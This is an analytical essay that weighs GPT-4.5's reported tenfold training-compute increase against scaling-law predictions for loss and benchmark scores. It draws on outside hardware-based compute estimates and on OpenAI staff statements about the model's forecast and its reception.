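# Whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as scaling laws predicted for its training compute

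## What scaling laws predict, and why ten times the compute counts as half a generation

GPT-4.5 is a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released as a "research preview" on 27 February 2025. OpenAI trained it with roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-4, its model of March 2023. Many people who tried it had hoped for a large improvement and found a modest one. Some took this as a sign that making models bigger had stopped working. Others replied that a tenfold increase in computation was never going to produce more than that. Judging who is right requires knowing how much a model should improve when it is trained with ten times the computation. Researchers can answer part of that question with formulas called scaling laws.

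### Training compute and test loss

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge quantity of text through the model, which at every point gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the tokens that really came next would have had higher probabilities. Post-training then uses instructions, human preferences or checkable tasks to shape how the model answers. Until recently, pre-training most language models took about 100 times more compute than post-training them, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

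Training compute is the total arithmetic in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a good approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. Predicting the token takes about 2 of those, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes the other 4.

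Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5% (as a geometric average). At a loss of 1.78, which is 11% lower, that probability is about 17%.

### The power law and the floor under it

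Kaplan and colleagues, nearly all of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the test loss of each. When they chose the best model size for each budget and had enough data, loss followed a power law in training compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on how text is split into tokens and cancels out when comparing two models. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, which is a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.794, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, likewise says that with exponents this small, large multiplicative increases in compute may bring only modest reductions in loss. It also warns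 that the law is a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another.

This formula heads towards zero loss, which cannot be right. Someone who reads "My sister's name is" cannot know the next word, however clever they are. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but noted that the curve must flatten eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula:

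L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and can't be removed by more compute. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind also changed the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as much text. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but over four times as much text. Chinchilla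 did better on a large range of tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, where it led by more than 7 percentage points. So a developer gets the predicted loss only if it divides the compute well. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In the formula, those numbers give a data penalty of about 0.22 and a size penalty of about 0.06. GPT-3 had too little training text for its size, so a successor could gain from fixing that as well as from extra compute.

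*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants in this formula. It reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fit did not match them. Most of the mismatch came from rounding in the published constants, and the rest from fitting software that had stopped too early. The refit raises the floor E from 1.69 to 1.82.

With the best split between model size and data, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor using the original constants, and 34% using the refit. But a model as large as GPT-4 is already close to the floor, so this is a small share of the total loss. The table shows the predicted reduction starting from 2.1e25 FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros), the estimate of GPT-4's training compute in the database *Compute-intensive models*. One row comes from *Logarithmic-time Schedules for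 Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a training-algorithms paper that fitted a curve with two slopes, steep for small models and shallow for large ones.

| Formula | Cut in total loss, 10 times the compute | Cut in total loss, 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, exponent 0.050 (Kaplan and colleagues) | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Two slopes, floor 0.11 (*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*) | 6.5% | 12.6% |
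| Floor 1.69 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Floor 1.82 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 1.5% | 2.4% |

These rows show that "ten times the compute cuts loss by 11%" holds only for the version without a floor. The 2.1% in the third row and the 30% cut in removable loss are the same reduction, divided by different totals. With a floor, each further tenfold increase in compute also cuts total loss by a smaller percentage. On Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a tenfold increase from GPT-3's compute would have cut it by 3.8%. The rows are not forecasts for GPT-4.5, because each extends a curve thousands of times beyond the largest run it was fitted to, and the teams measured loss on different text.

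The formulas differ less on existing data than the table suggests. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys the published exponents and finds that nearly every study gets about 0.05 when it fits a curve with no floor, as do Hoffmann and colleagues' data. Their better-known exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the loss above the floor. Small runs do not determine the floor precisely. In the paper's own experiments, the exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on how high a floor the fit allowed.

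### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

A developer can improve on this by fitting the curve to its own models, trained with its own methods. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from that run. The forecast matched the final loss, which OpenAI measured on its internal codebase, text that was not in the training data.

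OpenAI did not publish the constants, but *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* estimated them by digitising the published chart. It found a floor of about 0.92 bits per word and an exponent of about 0.120. With those values, ten times the compute removes about 24% of the loss above the floor.

Staff also forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, this time from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one the report shows, was very accurate. The forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group.

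This is good evidence that OpenAI could extrapolate loss a long way. GPT-4 used 10,000 times the compute of the models behind its forecast, and GPT-4.5 required extending the extrapolation by another factor of ten. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could predict scores, because the coding forecast covered one kind of task, left out the hardest problems, and used a transformed pass rate that behaves more smoothly than a plain percentage. OpenAI also warned that some capabilities remain hard to predict, citing Hindsight Neglect, a task on which smaller models had got worse as they grew but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

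### Why ten times is half a step

Training compute rose about 100 times with each whole GPT number, according to Epoch AI, until GPT-5, which probably used less than GPT-4.5. Half a generation, or a "point five", corresponds to ten times the compute because scaling laws depend on ratios. Going from 1 to 10 units of compute reduces loss (or the loss above the floor) by the same proportion as going from 10 to 100, so a hundredfold increase consists of two equal steps of ten times each. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, each step cuts loss by 11%, and the two together cut it by 21%.

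The published estimates fit the convention fairly well. At six FLOP per parameter per token, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15e23 FLOP, and the blog post *GPT-4 Predictions* quotes 3.14e23 from Epoch AI's dataset. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1e25 FLOP, about 67 times as much, or 91% of a hundredfold step on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's technical report withheld GPT-4's compute, so this is an outside estimate and the gap between 67 and 100 means little. The midpoint between the two models on that scale is about 2.6e24 FLOP, roughly eight times GPT-3's compute and an eighth of GPT-4's. The convention would put GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at this midpoint, but OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's compute, so we can't check this.

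The name GPT-4.5 suits a model with half a generation's increase in compute. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), a blog post from release day, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to the model, as putting its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Anyone who expected as large an improvement as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was expecting a tenfold increase in compute to achieve what had previously taken a hundredfold increase.

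On the formulas with a floor of 1.69 or 1.82, a tenfold increase in compute delivers about 60% of the fall in loss that a hundredfold increase would bring. Chinchilla beat Gopher on equal compute, so raw FLOP leave out part of what makes one model better than another. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. Past jumps between GPT numbers reflect both factors, so a new model with ten times the FLOP but few improvements in algorithms or data would look weak by comparison even if the scaling law held perfectly.

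### From loss to test scores

Users see a model's answers, not its test loss, and benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with an answer key) score those answers. One can also fit a line through compute and benchmark scores, but this benchmark trend is a separate, looser claim than a scaling law. The usual method, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it, first fits loss against compute, then fits the benchmark score against loss. The second fit can go wrong even when the first is excellent.

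A score has a bottom and a top, so it cannot rise evenly forever. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat it as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The constant s sets how steep the curve is. With s at 1, a model that gains one unit of capability goes from 5% to 12% if it starts three units below the benchmark's difficulty, from 38% to 62% if it starts half a unit below, and from 88% to 95% if it starts two units above. The same improvement therefore raises the score by 7, 24 or 7 percentage points. On questions with four options, guessing alone earns 25%, which shrinks each of these gains by a quarter. Mistakes in the answer key can also keep the top of the curve below 100%. We can infer little about the size of a step from a single score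 unless we know where on the curve the older model stood.

Test loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, but a benchmark may depend on only a few of them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that this averaging hides information needed to predict scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the wrong options. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still get the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer rose even more.

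Researchers disagree about how predictable scores are in practice. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed noise or no trend. The pattern could also depend on whose models were tested. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scaled erratically in one research group's models and cleanly in another's.

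Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, take the opposite view. Working at Apple, they skipped loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

This also gives an S-shaped curve. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the curve on runs of up to 6e21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute on twelve popular benchmarks. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In their tests, the direct method predicted scores better than the two-stage one, where errors compound.

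Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve well-known benchmarks and, when fitting, dropped every run that scored within 5 points of chance, where results are noisy. Lourie and colleagues kept all 46 tasks. They also point out that one of these, a reading test called BoolQ, showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. So scores seem to be predictable to within a few points on a decent benchmark, in the middle of its range, for models that share a training recipe. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports errors of a similar size across 66 tasks, with an average error of 3.56% for standard S-shaped fits and 1.99% for a neural network that learns from past score curves.

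*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews a finding that loss tracks capability closely when models share the same pre-training data, even if their size, architecture and tokenizer differ. Krajewski and colleagues likewise fixed the data mixture and, for their main fit, the ratio of tokens to parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can also shift scores substantially with no change in pre-training compute. The effect varies by test. On multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well before and after training on human feedback.

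A benchmark trend drawn through models from several companies controls for none of this. If the error is 2 points on average and above 5 on some tests even under laboratory conditions, then a gap of 2 or 3 points between GPT-4.5 and the trend line is not evidence of a real difference, though a gap of 15 points would be.

GPT-4.5 could therefore have matched the trend for test loss but not the trend for benchmark scores, or the reverse. Outsiders cannot check whether its test loss was what OpenAI's curve predicted, so they depend on what OpenAI has chosen to disclose. They can compare its scores against the benchmark trends themselves, but they first have to decide which trend to use and which earlier model to measure from.

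## Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute, parameter count or amount of training text. The claim that it used ten times GPT-4's compute comes from OpenAI's staff and one early tester. Outsiders can estimate the compute from what they know about the chips OpenAI used and how long the run took. This gives about 2.6e26 FLOP, or 12.5 times the estimate for the original 2023 GPT-4. Both estimates are rough, and a true ratio anywhere from 5 to 30 would not be surprising, so they are consistent with the tenfold claim but do not confirm it.

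### Who gave the figure of ten

Karpathy's remark in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* is the clearest version because it mentions both pre-training compute and GPT-4. But a few days of early access couldn't have shown him how much compute the training used, so the figure presumably came from OpenAI or from the convention behind the model's name.

The people who trained GPT-4.5 talked about the same jump in a discussion that OpenAI recorded and Lockwood quotes in *GPT-4.5*. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and that no single cluster of chips had enough compute for it, so they had to spread the run over several. He was talking about hardware, so he probably meant the raw number of operations. But he was describing the team's goal, and the final count may have differed.

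Other versions of the claim add little. The newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* (2025) says "possibly 10x more" computation, based on a general remark by OpenAI about what each order of magnitude of compute brings. Sullivan's *OpenAI unveils its new GPT-4.5 large language model* (2025) uses a different baseline from Karpathy's, giving a tenfold increase over GPT-4o, the faster and cheaper model that OpenAI released in May 2024.

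A ratio from inside OpenAI has a big advantage over outside calculations because OpenAI knows the compute of both models and doesn't have to guess GPT-4's. Converting that ratio to FLOP still requires outsiders to estimate GPT-4's compute. Ten times the estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP gives 2.1e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is only as reliable as the GPT-4 estimate.

### Parameters and training text

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply 6 FLOP by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For GPT-4 and its successors, only active parameters count, because these models are reportedly "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token.

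In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the institute Ai2, suggested that five times the parameters and twice the data would make ten times the compute. That would give GPT-4.5 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion active. He put GPT-4 at over 1 trillion parameters, with about 200 billion active, and mentioned rumours that GPT-4o had as few as 60 billion active. Lambert warned that he had no leaked information and that his estimates had large error bars.

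Lambert's numbers multiply to six rather than ten, since going from 200 billion to 600 billion active parameters triples the compute and using twice the data doubles it. Reports put GPT-4's training text at 13 trillion tokens. Training a model with 600 billion active parameters on twice that much text would take 9.4e25 FLOP, about 4.5 times the estimate for GPT-4. To reach 2.1e26 FLOP with the same number of active parameters, OpenAI would have needed about 58 trillion tokens. That seems like a lot, given that one of the speakers Lockwood quotes described OpenAI as "much more data bound" from GPT-4.5 onwards, at least for some kinds of data. OpenAI could have trained on the same text more than once, or the model could have had more active parameters than Lambert thought.

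Lambert started from the view that GPT-4.5 used about ten times more compute, then looked for factors that would produce that increase. His calculation therefore shows what a tenfold increase might look like, but it is not independent evidence that one happened.

GPT-4.5's price suggests that it is a very large model. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, which was 30 times GPT-4o's price and 2.5 times the launch price of the standard version of GPT-4. But this is weak evidence of size, because price also depends on the profit margin, the chips used to run the model and how many customers OpenAI expected. Price also doesn't indicate how much text the model was trained on.

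### Chips and days

The best outside evidence concerns hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills in its database, gives the formula:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. In large training runs it is typically 30% to 50%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

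As part of a study of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, for 90 to 165 days. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. Epoch AI based the chip count on satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. It based the duration on a run that probably began in May and ended in September, which would mean about 93 to 153 days.

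Epoch AI used these ranges to estimate cost and did not turn them into FLOP, but the conversion is short. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic (a teraFLOP is a trillion FLOP). For utilisation, 40% is a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's notes on other models record 38% to 41% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model and 41% to 42% for Nvidia's Nemotron-4, both trained on H100s. At the low ends of the ranges:

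- 40,000 chips × 989 teraFLOP per second = 3.96e19 FLOP per second at peak
- at 40% utilisation, 1.58e19 FLOP per second
- over 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, 1.2e26 FLOP

The same calculation gives the other columns below. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. A ratio's fraction of a generation step is its base-10 logarithm divided by two, since a full step is a factor of 100, which has a logarithm of 2.

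| | Low ends | Geometric middle | High ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2e26 | 2.6e26 | 5.6e26 |
| Ratio to original GPT-4 at 2.1e25 | 6 | 12.5 | 27 |
| Fraction of a generation step | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

A 90-day run on all 100,000 chips would use 3.1e26 FLOP, or 15 times GPT-4's training compute. This combines the low end of the range for training time with the high end of the range for chip count.

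None of these estimates amounts to a full generation step. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) puts the pre-training compute GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern at 1e27 FLOP. A strict hundredfold increase on 2.1e25 FLOP would be about twice that. Even the high ends of the estimates are well below both figures.

### The estimate for GPT-4

The ratio's denominator, GPT-4's compute, is also an outside estimate. The blogger tmychow estimated it in three ways in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* (2025). Reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens of training text give 2.2e25 FLOP. Reports that OpenAI ran 25,000 A100s (the chip before the H100, with a peak of 312 teraFLOP per second) for three months at 33% utilisation give 2.0e25. Multiplying GPT-3's 3e23 by 100 gives 3e25, but this should not count as evidence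 here because it assumes the convention we want to test. tmychow settled on 2.5e25, which would lower the middle ratio from 12.5 to 10.5.

The first two routes agree well, but both rely on secondhand reporting, and the leaked details may share a source. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 is also based on hardware and training duration, and its guide describes the underlying reports as secondhand. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the duration as 90 to 100 days.

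In the middle case, GPT-4.5's training run used about 13 times as much compute as GPT-4's. This is the product of four factors: about 2.5 times as many chips, chips 3.2 times as fast, a run about 1.35 times as long, and utilisation 1.2 times as high. The faster chips contributed most to the increase.

### How uncertain the ratio is

The outer columns of the table exaggerate the spread because each combines two unlikely values. If the errors in chip count and duration are independent, there is about a 1% chance that both fall below their 10th percentiles. Combining the two ranges as independent lognormal distributions gives an 80% range of about 1.5e26 to 4.6e26 FLOP. Letting utilisation also vary between 30% and 50% widens this slightly, to 1.4e26 to 4.7e26 FLOP. The errors may even offset each other, because if OpenAI had planned a fixed amount of training, a bigger cluster would have finished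 sooner.

The estimate of GPT-4's compute adds at least as much uncertainty. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 2.6e26 FLOP, that would be about 6 to 32 times as much as GPT-4. Combining the uncertainty in both estimates gives an 80% range of roughly 5 to 30 times, or 0.35 to 0.74 of a generation step. This calculation is rough, so the ends of the range are only approximate.

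Some evidence favours a lower figure within the range, and some a higher one. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen says that training a large model often involves stopping, working out what is going on and restarting. If the 90 to 165 days include such pauses, 40% utilisation is too high for the whole period. The OpenAI team also recalled a big boost in performance after fixing some early problems, which Lockwood takes to mean that the run began far slower than planned. With the 33% utilisation reported for GPT-4, the middle estimate falls to 2.2e26, or about 10 times GPT-4's compute. However, Tootoonchian's remark about several clusters leaves open the possibility that some of the chips were outside Goodyear, in which case counting only the chips at Goodyear would give too low a figure.

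Training compute can also be estimated from cost, although this isn't independent of the chip estimates. Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, each $100 million buys about 7e25 FLOP. Epoch AI later used a round figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, which would buy 1.4e26 FLOP, or nearly 7 times GPT-4's compute. In a note to the same article, it put the cost slightly below the $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, and $500 million would buy 3.6e26 FLOP, or 17 times GPT-4's compute. Sullivan wrote that training a model this big could cost close to $1 billion, which at the same price would buy 7.1e26 FLOP, above every column of the table.

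### Sixteen bits or eight

These conversions assume 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the same chips would have performed twice as many operations in the same number of days. The totals in the three columns would then be 2.5e26, 5.3e26 and 1.1e27 FLOP, or 12, 25 and 54 times GPT-4's training compute.

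There is some reason to think OpenAI did at least part of this. *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement* (uzyn, 2025) points out that OpenAI said in the launch video that it had trained the model aggressively at low precision. "Low precision" may not mean 8 bits throughout, and a real run would probably get less than the full doubling because moving data between chips also takes time.

Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. That makes sense for scaling laws, where compute stands in for parameters times tokens. If training works about as well at lower precision, doubling the operations lets a developer train a bigger model or use more text. But because the operation count depends on which precision OpenAI used, the hardware evidence alone can't distinguish a tenfold increase from a twentyfold one. A tenfold increase fits the middle of Epoch AI's ranges if OpenAI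 used 16-bit arithmetic, and the low ends if it used 8-bit.

### A much lower figure from benchmark scores

In mid-2025, Epoch AI published a list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, which included GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP. That is 3 times GPT-4's compute and a quarter of the middle hardware estimate. Taken at face value, this figure would mean that GPT-4.5 was a quarter of a generation step and that there was little reason to expect much from it.

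Epoch AI based this number on test scores rather than hardware, the method it used when developers had disclosed too little. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knew, then read off how much compute would normally produce the new model's score. The final estimate was the median over all the benchmarks. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with errors of up to a factor of 5. The figures 6.4e25 and 2.6e26 differ by a factor of about 4, which is large but within that range.

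This figure can't be used to test whether GPT-4.5 was on trend. If a model does worse than its compute would predict, the method assigns it less compute, and the model then appears to have done exactly as well as predicted. Epoch AI's guide says to leave such estimates out of any comparison between compute and benchmark scores. The figure does show that GPT-4.5's scores resembled those of a model with about 6.4e25 FLOP, on curves fitted to the Llama 3 family and models at least as efficient.

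Another entry in the same list suggests that Epoch AI may not have been very confident in the 6.4e25 figure. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5e26, groups GPT-4.5 with xAI's Grok-3 as "next-generation" models of comparable scale, and the list puts Grok-3 at 4.6e26.

Epoch AI labelled the GPT-4.5 figure "Low-precision". Its database uses three other labels, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces from data retrieved in November 2026. "Confident" means a 90% interval extending a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" a factor of 10, and "Speculative" a factor of 31. "Likely" includes estimates based on the size of a data centre that Epoch AI is tracking, as in the Goodyear calculation. "Speculative" includes guesses based on models with similar capabilities, which is close to the benchmark method. The guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, even though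 the interval Epoch AI calculated for GPT-4 extends only a factor of about 2.5 below the central figure and 2 above it.

### The ratio to GPT-4o

Most people who tried GPT-4.5 in February 2025 compared it with GPT-4o, the model they had been using. Epoch AI's spending study estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP (10th to 90th percentile). The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.2e25, almost the same as the estimate for the original GPT-4. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 12 times that midpoint, 5 times the top of GPT-4o's range and 26 times the bottom.

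So Sullivan's "10 times" over GPT-4o may be roughly right, even though Karpathy was comparing with GPT-4. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4o at 3.8e25 FLOP, which would make the ratio 7, but that estimate of GPT-4o's compute also comes from benchmark scores. Some outsiders think GPT-4o used about 1e26 FLOP, twice the top of Epoch AI's range, which would mean GPT-4.5 used only about 3 times as much.

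If Epoch AI's range is right, OpenAI used about the same training compute for GPT-4o as for the original GPT-4, and made it a better model through better methods, data and post-training. Expectations for GPT-4.5 can therefore differ greatly depending on which of the two models is the baseline.

### Raw or effective compute

"Ten times" could mean ten times the arithmetic or ten times the effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency. OpenAI's wording is confusing on this point. In the system card it published on release day, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x" and, in the same sentence, as "not a frontier model". OpenAI soon replaced the card, and according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* (2025), the new version omitted both phrases.

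Taken literally, the phrase means that OpenAI could reach a given level of performance with less than a tenth of the arithmetic. If it also used ten times the arithmetic, effective compute rose more than a hundredfold, which is a full generation step. That is hard to reconcile with the name GPT-4.5, unless the naming convention counts only raw compute. The Algorithmic Bridge took the phrase to refer to the cost of running the model, but it is hard to see why a model that needed a tenth of the arithmetic per answer would sell for 2.5 times the price. Or the writer may simply have meant that OpenAI used more than ten times the compute. We can't infer the meaning from the phrase's removal, since OpenAI may have cut the sentence because of the words about the frontier.

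Chen's explanation to Kantrowitz is ambiguous in a different way. He said OpenAI can predict the results of an order of magnitude more training compute "and in efficiency improvements", and that GPT-4.5 matched what a model with that name should be. He could have meant a tenfold increase from compute and efficiency combined, or ten times the compute with efficiency gains on top.

The hardware evidence counts against the first reading, in which the tenfold increase combines raw compute and efficiency. If efficiency had doubled since GPT-4, raw compute would have risen only fivefold, to about 1.05e26 FLOP, just below the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges. If efficiency had quadrupled, raw compute would be 5.3e25, less than half of those low ends. The reading could still be right if the GPT-4 estimate is too low, since a fivefold increase from 4.4e25 gives 2.2e26. Otherwise, OpenAI's efficiency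 must have barely improved in the two years between the models, which seems unlikely. tmychow assumes that efficiency improves fourfold each year, or sixteenfold over two years. On that assumption, a combined tenfold increase would mean that GPT-4.5 used less raw compute than GPT-4, which the chip estimates rule out. Karpathy's mention of pre-training compute and Tootoonchian's mention of clusters also suggest that the tenfold figure refers to raw compute.

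The choice greatly affects how much improvement people should have expected. If effective compute rose tenfold over the original GPT-4, they should have expected half a generation's improvement. If raw compute rose about tenfold and efficiency also improved, they should have expected more than half a generation, or more than a full one with tmychow's sixteenfold efficiency gain. The choice matters less for the comparison with GPT-4o. OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 in the month it released GPT-4o, and the system card describes GPT-4.5 as building on GPT-4o, with similar post-training methods. GPT-4o therefore probably already had much of the efficiency gained since 2023, so the ratio of raw compute between those two models is closer to the ratio of effective compute.

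## OpenAI's own projection and the reports of disappointment inside the company

OpenAI's staff have said that GPT-4.5 improved as much as the company had forecast. Press reports and former employees say the model fell short of what the company wanted. Both accounts could be right, because the forecast seems to have been about test loss, while the disappointment was about what the model could do. OpenAI published no loss curve that included GPT-4.5 for almost 21 months after the release, so outsiders could not check the staff's claim. In November 2026 it published the model's loss, but not the forecast.

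### What OpenAI said it had forecast

On release day, Kantrowitz asked Mark Chen whether adding similar amounts of compute and data still brought the same returns or the returns had begun to tail off. "No, we are seeing the same returns," Chen replied. He said that OpenAI projects performance from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 was the point "at that next order of magnitude".

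Chen did not say what he meant by performance. He could have meant test loss, which OpenAI had forecast well for GPT-4, or benchmark scores, which are much harder to forecast. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.5's gains on traditional benchmarks resembled those from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* (2025). Outsiders can test that claim against public scores. The only figures Chen gave Kantrowitz were that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday use and almost 70% for knowledge work. Those rates depend on tone and post-training as well as pre-training, and Chen gave no forecast to compare them with.

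OpenAI's staff were more specific in April 2025, when Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, recorded a discussion with Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam, who had worked on the model. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary of the recording with quotations, says the project's goal was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. "Ten times smarter" has no unit, but it probably meant as good as would be expected from a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute.

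The measure they discussed was test loss. One speaker said the GPT models have two defining features: developers can predict their test loss, and "lower test loss means greater intelligence", in ways that are hard to pin down. OpenAI had good evidence for the first claim, which is a scaling law. The second is an observation about past models, with no formula for how much intelligence a given fall in loss should add.

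Other remarks in the discussion suggest that GPT-4.5 was a less clean test of the forecast than Chen implied. The team said that some changes it made during the run worked "better than anticipated", and that it was surprised by how different parts of the work scaled. It also found a bug mid-run in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the software library it was using. The final loss therefore reflected repairs and improvements that the original forecast could not have included. A model could match its forecast because an unexpectedly bad start and unexpectedly good fixes cancelled out.

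OpenAI may also have been short of data. "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce," one speaker said, and Deciphr AI also quotes a remark that there is "a ceiling to how deep of an insight" a GPT model can gain from its data. If OpenAI could not find the 3.2 times as much text that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula calls for, loss should have fallen by less than the ideal curve predicts, but a forecast that allowed for the shortage would still have come true. "On target" could therefore mean that the loss matched the ideal curve or that it matched a forecast adjusted for limited data, and nobody in either conversation said which.

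### Why OpenAI tests on its own code

OpenAI measured loss on its internal codebase, as it had for GPT-4. A model that trains on most of the internet has probably seen any public test text, or something similar, and may predict it well from memory. A change to the training algorithm that only made the model better at memorising would look like an increase in intelligence. OpenAI keeps its codebase private, so the model should not have seen it in training. The speakers called this their best test across many models and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code).

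The test has gaps, though. Chen told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 had "a lot more world knowledge", but obscure facts about history or medicine are little help in predicting OpenAI's software. The test also averages over all tokens, so a closing bracket that any model can predict counts as much as the token that decides whether a function works. Finally, it measures the model before post-training, so it misses most of what shapes the answers users see.

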